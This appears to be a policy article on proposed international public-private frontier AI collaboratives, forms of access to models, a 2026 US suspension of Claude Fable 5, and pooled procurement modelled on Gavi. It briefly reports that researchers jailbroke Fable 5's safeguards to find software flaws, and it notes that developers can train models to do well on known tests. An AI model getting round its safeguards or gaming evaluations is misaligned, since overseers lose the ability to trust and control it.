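# Proposals for an International Public-Private Frontier AI Collaborative, and How It Would Distribute Access

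## What an international frontier AI collaborative would be

An international frontier AI collaborative is a proposed partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build the most capable AI systems and share access to them among many countries. The name comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which describes four bodies the world might set up to deal with advanced AI, including a Frontier AI Collaborative. Other researchers have since proposed similar plans under names such as "Airbus for AI" or "CERN for AI", after the European aircraft maker and particle-physics laboratory. The plans are meant to address the problem that very few organisations can afford to build such systems, while many countries may come to depend on them.

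### Frontier AI and its cost

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems differ from software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines them as systems that can perform a variety of tasks, from producing text, images and audio to taking actions on a computer. The frontier moves quickly. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A partnership that spent three years negotiating a purchase might therefore end up distributing systems its members already had.

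A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers a little at a time until the network's output fits the data. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. In inference, computers use the finished model's weights to work out an answer to a user's question. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run the calculations, but not always the same kind. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud business offers one chip design for training and another for inference.

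Most users of frontier AI have access through an application programming interface (API), which means they send requests over the internet to the developer's machines and get answers back. The developer keeps the model's weights, sets the price and can cut users off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with adequate hardware can run the model without asking permission. There are several degrees of access in between.

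The cost of training keeps most countries out of frontier AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including data, specialist staff and compute, at hundreds of millions of US dollars. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the compute behind frontier models has grown by an estimated four to five times a year, and costs have risen with each generation, so a country that pays for only one model soon falls behind. Ho and colleagues cited a press report on the American developer Anthropic's four-year, $5 billion plan to compete with OpenAI. Even spending on that scale does not guarantee a place at the frontier. In *The Moonshot*, the commentator Leicht observes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now rents out compute to Anthropic, and he infers that firms see no business case in being second-best. Middle powers,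 the countries that have substantial AI talent, money or industry but cannot sustain frontier development alone, are in an even weaker position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that they cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology.

Using a model costs far less than making one. According to Stanford figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Countries that own no training chips can download smaller open-weight models, run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further and argues that the leading open reasoning models of early 2026, most of them Chinese, cost amounts that a wide range of states could afford. That seems to conflict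 with the figure of "hundreds of millions", but a footnote in Ho and colleagues helps reconcile the two. The compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years, even as training a new frontier model gets more expensive. Much of the case for pooling money therefore depends on how much the latest year or two of progress is worth to a country, and on whether it is content to take older models from someone else.

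### One institution out of four

Ho and colleagues wrote when many proposals for international AI governance were appearing. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to govern "superintelligence", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Many such plans started from an existing organisation in another field. Ho (2023) called these analogies a useful start in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for his employer, Google DeepMind, but warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

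He and his co-authors therefore listed the jobs before the bodies that would do them. Four jobs concern research and its spread: conducting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. Four more concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does in its field. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would handle the rules. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, would give leading researchers the compute and models they need to make AI more reliable.

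The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop frontier AI and distribute access to it. Its closest analogues in the paper are Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. A chart in the paper matches each job with existing international efforts. It lists the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7 under consensus-building, but lists no efforts under developing and distributing frontier AI.

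Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies a Collaborative might well buy from. The paper does lean towards working through industry, by contracting for access or funding innovation. It does so because advanced systems are expensive to develop, a reason that has grown stronger since the paper was written.

### Two purposes and two ways of getting the technology

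Ho and colleagues describe two possible purposes for the Collaborative, one of which is to bring the technology to societies that commercial development serves badly. Private developers may build systems that handle a country's language poorly or reflect values foreign to it. They may charge more than poorer users can pay. They may also protect proprietary information by refusing the deeper access that a local firm or ministry would need to build something new on a model. A Collaborative could pool money from member states and development programmes, obtain suitable systems, price them fairly, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need. It would also have to improve the skills, power supply, connectivity and institutions without which access is of little use, which Ho and colleagues call absorptive capacity.

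The Collaborative's other purpose, which the authors call more speculative, is political. It would serve as a legitimate channel through which countries get powerful AI. If run responsibly, it could offer membership, and with it safe access, to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with capable technology of its own might also ease a race between states, because falling behind a rival would matter less. Its experts could use strong systems to study threats early, repair security holes in critical infrastructure, or check that others comply with AI rules.

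These purposes have different requirements. A programme for underserved societies can do a great deal with a modest model that works in the right languages and is cheap to run. A coalition that hopes to stabilise a race between great powers needs technology near the frontier, and members it can trust with that technology.

For either purpose, the Collaborative could acquire or develop systems. Acquiring covers anything from a bulk contract for API access to a licence for the weights, as well as commissioning work that no company would otherwise do, such as a model for a neglected language. Ho and colleagues mention Gavi's advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to specification. Members who acquire systems avoid the cost of training but stay dependent on a supplier, who can change the terms unless the contract gives them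 the weights permanently.

If the Collaborative develops its own model, it hires the staff, secures the compute, trains the model and holds the weights itself, so no supplier can cut it off. But it must pay to train every new generation, and for the data-centre computing needed to run the model (inference).

In the paper's chart, distribution gets a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology, and development gets a "maybe". Both get a "maybe" for addressing geopolitical risk. These ratings seem right. A clinic benefits from a useful model no matter who trained it, but a government that fears losing access benefits considerably from having trained the model itself.

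### Where the definition stops

A collaborative is an arrangement in which several governments and companies acquire or develop frontier AI and share the use of it across borders. This shared use distinguishes it from similar institutions. The Commission would share findings, and the Governance Organization would set common rules. The AI Safety Project comes closer because it would also obtain models from leading developers, but its researchers would study those models rather than supply them to member countries. A pure research laboratory is not a collaborative either. It may train models in order to publish papers, but its member governments gain only knowledge, with no service for their hospitals or tax offices.

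The label "CERN for AI" is ambiguous. Ho and colleagues use CERN as a model for safety research, while the Centre for Future Generations, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, uses the phrase for a proposal to address Europe's lack of its own trustworthy AI.

A subsidised national company is not a collaborative either, because one government sets the terms and other countries are customers. In *A New National Purpose*, the former British party leaders Blair and Hague (2023) call for Britain to develop "sovereign" general-purpose AI for its own public services and also to lead a multilateral effort. Only the multilateral effort could become a collaborative.

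A shared public supercomputer is harder to classify, because it counts as a collaborative only if its members share a frontier model and not just machine time. Suppose ten governments pay for one and grant time on it to one another's universities and start-ups. This gives AI developers computing time they badly need, but no member receives a frontier model. A university with a few thousand hours can run experiments or adapt an open-weight model, but can do little else. If the governments instead reserve the machine for months, train one leading model on it with a company, and let every member use the result, they have formed a collaborative by developing a model. They can also form one by acquiring a model, if they install a licensed commercial model on the machine and run it for every member's ministries.

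### The calls that came before

The earlier proposals that Ho and colleagues cite all describe bodies somewhat different from this one. In *A Favorable International Technology Order* (2021), the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded states that would coordinate research, investment and export controls and offer alternatives to digital infrastructure made in China. Within the coalition, an International Digital Democracy Initiative would help fund the adoption of AI abroad. A separate Multilateral AI Research Institute, centred in the United States, would conduct joint research, and the US government would pay its start-up costs. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a white paper supporting the institute, explicitly says that the institute would reinforce American leadership as a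 research hub.

In February 2023, Blair and Hague proposed that Britain lead a scientific effort "at the forefront of AI" under liberal democratic oversight, inspired by CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion experiment ITER. In the same report, they suggest giving developing countries access to British supercomputers and advanced AI as aid in kind, and they cite President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" campaign, which sought to share nuclear technology safely. Britain alone would provide this aid and set its terms.

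The investor Ian Hogarth approached the subject out of concern for safety. His Financial Times essay of April 2023, as Longreads summarised it in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), urged companies to collaborate instead of competing, spend more on research into controlling AI, and accept some government oversight. Ho and colleagues also cite an article in Nature in which Arthur Spirling recommended open-source models to scientists. Ho and colleagues added the idea of a single body that would handle both development and distribution, with the companies as partners.

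### The authors' own doubts

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" is lukewarm about a Collaborative. It says the obstacles to benefiting underserved societies "run much deeper than access alone". A Collaborative would have to pay for education and infrastructure and help local firms grow, at substantial cost, and the paper is unsure whether it would do more good than other development programmes. The paper is also unsure about the political purpose. Technology powerful enough to affect international stability is also dangerous if it spreads, and the paper leaves open whether any institution could strike the right balance. It does not claim that its grouping of jobs into four institutions is the most promising one. Ho's summary for DeepMind is milder, saying that the obstacles might keep a Collaborative "from optimising its impact", whereas the paper questions whether a Collaborative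 is worth choosing at all.

The doubt about development has grown stronger since 2023. Falling inference prices and open-weight models have partly addressed the complaint about price and access without any Collaborative. They have not supplied reliable electricity, connectivity or trained staff, which the proposal describes as likely difficulties for a Collaborative. The proposal is also thin as a plan for an institution. It has no budget, no list of members, and no rules for voting or for dividing access among countries.

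### Later proposals

Most of the later plans are aimed at a different audience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is addressed to "bridge powers", its term for middle powers. It describes an unpleasant choice between adopting American or Chinese systems, which risks data theft or restrictions on service, and holding back, which means falling behind economically and militarily. In an interview with Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations (*Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*), one contributor describes a neutral and collaborative "third option" that could lower the chance of war. This is close to the neutral coalition that Ho and colleagues considered speculative.

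Public AI (2025) presents the "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would produce open-source models. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025), anyone could use these models for free. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, start smaller, with pilot projects in fields such as green energy trade. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would have the United States lead. All of these plans emphasize building AI more than distributing it, although distribution was marked more firmly in the 2023 chart.

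| Date | Proposal and author | Members | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership (Belfield) | United States, United Kingdom, some EU and NATO allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia | Jointly funded computing cluster, with chip, cloud and AI companies as partners |
| September 2025 | "Airbus for AI" (Tan, Jackson, Berjon and Coyle, for Public AI) | Middle powers, for example in Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea | New laboratory that trains open-source base models |
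| November 2025 | Blueprint for multinational development (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | "Bridge powers" | Pooled resources for joint development |
| 2025 | "AI multilateralism" (Taylor and Tan) | Small coalition of middle powers and public-interest partners | Co-owned compute, data and models, over 36 months |
| Undated | "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | European countries | Building trustworthy AI capability within Europe |

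## What it means to have access to a frontier model

A ministry can have access to a frontier model by paying to use it through an API or by keeping the model's weights in its own data centre. If the developer withdraws its service, only a ministry with the weights still has a working model. There are other arrangements, both between these two and beyond them, and a collaborative would have to decide which to buy or build.

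### The ladder of access

The table ranks six forms of access by how much control each gives the holder.

| Form of access | What the holder can do | What the supplier can still take away |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an API | Send requests and build services on the answers | The whole service, or any part of it, at any time |
| The right to fine-tune | Adapt the model to a language, legal system or task | The adapted model as well, because it sits on the developer's machines |
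| A copy hosted in the country under the developer's control | Keep sensitive data at home and avoid relying on foreign data centres | Updates, support and permission to run the copy |
| Possession of the weights | Run, study and alter the model without asking anyone | Later versions and technical help, but not the copy itself |
| Possession of the training methods | Train a successor, given enough compute, data and staff | Newer methods, and any chips or data it provides |
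| A say in what is built next | Influence the languages, safeguards and priorities of future models | Whatever the agreement lets the other partners overrule or end |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as a country's court rulings. Usually the customer sends in the examples, and the developer trains the adapted version and keeps it on its own machines. A justice ministry may get much better answers this way, but it also becomes harder for it to change suppliers. If the developer retires the model, the ministry still has its court rulings but must start again with another supplier.

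A hosted copy addresses worries about data better than worries about politics. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announces that vetted American public-sector security teams can use Claude Mythos 5.2 inside AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud set aside for US government work. Another country could ask for a similar arrangement on its own soil, so that data such as tax records would never leave the country. But the developer would still be an American company, and if the US government ordered it to stop serving foreign users, it would have to comply wherever the servers were.

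An API user never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A country that holds the weights can keep running the model despite a contract dispute or a change of government abroad. It can also remove the safeguards, which is one reason developers guard the weights of their best models so closely. The weakness of this form of access is that the model becomes outdated, so a government that received weights in 2024 and nothing afterwards would have a permanent right to a system that few people still wanted.

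A team that has the training methods can train new models as older ones become outdated. These methods include the code, the ways of choosing and cleaning data, and engineers' knowledge of which experiments fail. A supplier cannot take away what the team has learned, but the team still needs chips, which other countries may control.

Influence over future models fits less neatly at the top of the ladder of access. A member of a joint project might vote on which languages the next model supports without ever holding its weights, and downloading an open-weight model gives no influence over its successor. Still, a country that wants future models to suit its schools and courts needs this influence, and no other form of access provides it.

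### How countries with the same form of access can differ

Two governments can have the same form of access to a model and still not benefit equally. Both may use it through an API, but one may get it on the day of release and the other six months later, when rivals have moved on to newer models.

They may also pay different prices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. At those prices, a ministry that fed in 100 million tokens of old software and received 10 million tokens of findings would pay $3,750 for a single pass. The programme's early participants could instead use up to $100 million in free credits.

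A right to use a model doesn't help a buyer much if the developer's servers are full, so the buyer may want a guaranteed share of inference capacity. Anthropic rationed Claude Fable 5 when it brought the model back in July 2026 after a suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers on most paid plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they had to buy separate credits to use it.

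Suppliers can also remove features. Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A foreign bank could therefore have access to Fable 5 but be unable to use it to find holes in its own software.

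Finally, some forms of access are easier to revoke than others. A buyer needs to know who can end the service, for what reasons and with how much notice. In June 2026, customers of Fable 5 learned that someone other than the developer could also end their service.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US government directed it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including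 Americans, but kept its other models running.

*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian news site AM.ee, reported that open Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and new ones started on the user's default model or Opus 4.8. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products to search their internal tools, customer systems and automated agents for anything that still called Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

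Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which was an "is informed" letter. The department's export bureau can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

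Lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. The regulation concerns particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner, including those in allied states. The bureau had also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Mayer Brown notes that the industry relied on them for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An essay in Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because export rules do not treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a transfer of technology. Handing over weights, by contrast, probably is a transfer. If that reading is right, a government has a stronger legal basis for blocking a delivery of weights than for blocking API access,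 but it must act before the delivery.

The weak legal basis did not help users much. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later on terms it had agreed with the company. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Buyers of API access should therefore assume a future order could come just as fast.

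The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its leading models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

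Americans got their access back first. On 26 June Commerce exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let more than 100 companies and institutions use it again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when its international partners could have Mythos 5. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

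### Who got into Mythos and Astra

Foreign governments had been asking for access to Anthropic's best models since April. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only to find and fix weaknesses.

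Nearly all of these early users were American. Until June, the only known non-American user was the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, according to *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu* in the Croatian technology magazine Bug.hr. Anthropic had already promised access to British banks, as The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* reported in April. Banks on the continent were also waiting. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get the model so that they could compete on equal terms, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate.

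On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new participants based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The company published no names. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* repeats a list that the Financial Times got from unnamed sources:

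- The countries include India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight in Europe, among them France and Germany.
- The public bodies include NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
- The companies include Samsung, SK Hynix, the payments network SWIFT and Euroclear, which provides infrastructure for financial markets.

No African or Latin American country appears on this list. Most entries are organisations, and a country that counts as having Mythos because a chipmaker or bank was admitted may have no access for its own ministries. None of the participants had a high level of access, either. They used the model through Anthropic's API or one of three American cloud services.

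The Commerce order came ten days later. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview while ENISA lost its access. ENISA had done nothing wrong. Someone else's jailbreak had prompted the order, and the order's nationality rule excluded ENISA.

OpenAI had similar dealings with Washington that month, and at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan writes that the government requested this, whereas Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, writes that the administration "barred" a public release. Either way, foreign customers faced a delay of some weeks.

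OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September, by feature. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised the model to ordinary subscribers and API customers within days, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. This kind of evaluation access is useful because it shows the British government what the model could do to a hospital network, but it does not let the hospital use the model to defend itself.

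Anthropic has since made its own tiers more formal. From October 2026, security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and those that qualify have fewer requests blocked.

### Dependence or weakness

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in its Blueprint that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependence and weakness. The June events, seven months later, strengthened that argument. It rests on four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

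One premise is that having the best systems matters a great deal. The Blueprint expects frontier states to make breakthroughs in productivity, science and military operations, and then to use their models to develop better ones, so that their lead keeps growing. The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity. The first 50 or so users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and anyone without such a model has to hope that attackers do not get one first. Some of the benefit does reach people without access. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and once its maintainers had fixed it, users in every country could install the repair. But a tax agency's private software gets no such help from abroad. For translation, teaching or routine office work, it is far from clear that using a model a few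 months behind the best would make a country weak.

Winter-Levy treats this premise as a variable, the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The other variable is the speed of progress. When progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States has the means and the motive to ration access, and the dilemma is real. If the premium is small, a country can buy or download something nearly as good.

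The least disputed part of the argument is its assumption that middle powers cannot build frontier systems separately. According to the Blueprint, the United States had AI compute equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, in October 2025. That was almost fourteen times the 79,000 that the other six G7 countries had combined.

The Blueprint also assumes that the leading countries will exploit their position, and it lists several ways they could do so: copying sensitive data, withholding the best capabilities, threatening to cut off service, building their own values into models, and demanding worse terms of trade. The Fable suspension proves that Washington can cut off its allies within hours, but it is weaker evidence of exploitation. Leicht thinks the government was responding to a domestic security worry and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. He takes little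 comfort from this, because allies cannot use bargaining to avoid a decision made without seriously considering their interests.

But the suspension was a mild test of the harm dependence can cause. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly any hospitals or ministries had reorganised around it. Customers still had Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference in capability between the two models. The Blueprint is concerned with a government losing every American model after relying on them for five years, and nobody yet knows what would happen in that case.

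The last premise is that frontier models have no good substitute, and open-weight models matter most here. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag about four months behind the frontier. The Blueprint gives two figures. Its comparison of strategies puts the lag at more than six months, while its discussion of copying from behind says that some open models nearly match closed ones "in certain capabilities", with a lag of only three months. The second figure may be lower because it covers only those capabilities, but the Blueprint does not explain the difference. The choice of figure matters because open models look like inferior substitutes if they lag by six months or more, whereas a three-month lag is not much longer than the eight weeks that ENISA and Samsung waited for Mythos Preview.

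The Blueprint also objects to open models on grounds that do not depend on the lag. Some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, rules out most military applications. Countries that always follow lose efficiency across their economies, while the leaders earn the money for the next round of development. Security agencies may also stop companies from publishing the weights of more dangerous models. The Blueprint concludes that only a laboratory run jointly by middle powers would give them both frontier capability and control.

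The objection about security agencies is the most serious because it would also undermine the lag figures. A comparison of released models leaves out those that developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, which is longer than Epoch's figure of four months. If that forecast is right, open models lag further in cybersecurity than in general.

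Even so, the choice between dependence and weakness is less stark than the Blueprint suggests. A country can use an American model through an API for most of its work and keep a recent open-weight model running on its own machines for essential services. It would still depend on foreign developers for its next model, and probably on foreign chips. But if another letter cut off access to the American model, the country's hospitals would fall back on the open-weight model, which might be a few months older but which no foreign government could switch off.

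## Buying access jointly from existing developers

Members of a collaborative could jointly contract with a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and share the access they buy, without training a model themselves. Ho and colleagues had something like this in mind when they pointed to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Governments have bought vaccines and medicines together for decades, and a collaborative could learn from that record, but its contract would have to account for the ways AI models differ from vaccines.

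### The steps of a joint purchase

The members would begin by adding up their demand. Each would estimate how many nurses, teachers, officials or small firms would use the service, and how heavily, then commit money for a fixed period. The commitment matters more than the estimate, because a developer will reserve computing capacity only for customers who are obliged to pay.

They would then write a specification that lists the languages the model must handle, with a minimum test score in each, and says where the developer may store personal data. It would also guarantee a level of uptime, meaning the share of time the service works. A guarantee of 99.9% still permits almost nine hours of failure a year. Members would also want to settle how soon they receive new models and how much notice they get before the developer withdraws an old one. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that ordinary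 API contracts and subscriptions are too unstable for a country to rely on, because the developers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover their own use and also set the terms on which local firms buy.

Once it had the specification, the collaborative would invite offers and negotiate with one or more developers. A single supplier might give a larger discount, but a second gives members an alternative if the first raises its prices or fails.

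Finally, the collaborative would charge richer members the full cost of the service and poorer members part of it, with donors covering the rest. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends a similar approach to shared computing in low- and middle-income countries, with tiered access that favours public-interest uses, open eligibility criteria, independent review, and software that users can move between providers.

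### How Gavi and the Global Fund buy

Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria are public-private partnerships outside the UN system. Both use pooled procurement, combining many buyers' orders to get lower prices, less paperwork and a more predictable market. According to KFF's *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* (2026), Gavi spent about $1.8 billion on vaccines and related supplies in 2024, and 54 countries were eligible for its support. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, does most of Gavi's buying. The Global Fund spent about $2.5 billion on health products, $1.8 billion of it through its pooled system.

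Both organisations decide eligibility largely by income, and donors pay for most of what they buy. Countries that receive Gavi's vaccines also pay a share of the cost, which rises as their economies grow until they pay all of it. Countries that no longer qualify for support can still order through the same system with their own money. Some poor governments can afford their share but cannot pay before delivery, so UNICEF offers them short-term credit. A collaborative would need to offer similar credit to finance ministries whose tax revenue arrives months after the developer's invoice.

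Relying on donors is a weakness. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, reports that Gavi raised just over $9 billion for 2026–2030 against a proposed budget of $11.9 billion, and the United States has halted its contributions. An AI fund would ask many of the same governments for money, without a comparable record of saving lives.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

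Pooled procurement works for products that already exist, while an advance market commitment is for products that companies have too little reason to make. Poor countries can pay only a little for a vaccine, and once a company has sunk money into a factory, buyers can press it to sell cheaply. Companies foresee this, so they build too small a factory or none. Donors can give them a reason to build by promising in advance to subsidize any company whose product meets a published specification and that accepts a price cap.

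In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to try this with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi ran the scheme. Each manufacturer had to promise a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received the same share of the fund. A company that offered 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was entitled to $375 million.

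The fund paid an extra $3.50 on each early dose. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, which earned each company $225 million from the fund. That covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, or 21% of each company's 300 million. Each company therefore received $7 per dose for those early doses and at most $3.50 for the rest. Countries contributed 20 cents or more per dose, depending on their income.

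The subsidy was deliberately tied to promised capacity. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, show that with a simple subsidy per dose, a monopolist could run a small factory and still collect the whole fund, though more slowly. A collaborative would face the same problem if it subsidised AI by the token. It would do better to pay for reserved capacity, so that the developer loses money when members find the service full.

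Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced them. Nobody knows how many would have done so without the commitment, but the researchers compare them with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world rate almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccines than for rotavirus vaccine. The researchers were not neutral, because they had helped design the scheme, but Gavi's final evaluation also concluded that it had probably raised coverage. The evaluation added that demand might have been high anyway.

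The results on price and research were poorer. The evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new vaccines. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and others were in late trials when the donors made their pledge. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières calculates in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only two suppliers until December 2019. It also blames the scheme for shortages that left an estimated 26 million children without the vaccine.

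Kremer and colleagues defend the high price. They argue that donors should err towards paying too much, because children die if a company refuses to take part. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, because both continued to take part when the price fell to $2.90.

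That defence is weaker for general-purpose AI. If one developer turns down a low offer, members can use another's model or an open-weight one, and losing access to one model is seldom fatal. A commitment also makes little sense for frontier models that developers are racing to build anyway. It suits products they neglect, such as a reliable medical assistant in Hausa or Quechua. The vaccine scheme had an independent committee to judge whether a product met the specification. An AI version would need one too, since developers can train a model to do well on a known test. Asking countries to pay a small share would add another check, because few ministries will pay for a model that nurses dislike using, even if it passes the test.

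### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

A vaccinated child stays protected whatever happens to the manufacturer, but a clinic that relies on a hosted model loses access the day the supplier withdraws it, as happened to customers of Fable 5 in June 2026. Gavi can also finance stockpiles of vaccines against yellow fever, meningitis and Ebola. Leicht points out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability, because a model needs computing power each time it answers a question.

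Models also go out of date much faster than vaccines. Gavi's pneumococcal contracts run until 2029, and the vaccine will still be useful then, but a ten-year contract signed in 2019 for a particular model would now provide something nearly worthless. A collaborative should therefore buy a level of service, such as the best model the developer sells to anyone, with each successor included within a month of release. Developers may resist such a clause because they do not know what their next model will cost to run.

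Access to AI also has to be paid for every year for each user, whereas a full course of three pneumococcal doses cost $10.50 at the capped price and was needed only once per child.

### What ten million users would cost

Suppose a collaborative serves ten million people, each of whom sends a model 1 million tokens a month and receives 0.2 million back. In September 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, each user would cost $4 a month for input and $4 for output, so the collaborative would pay $80 million a month, or $960 million a year.

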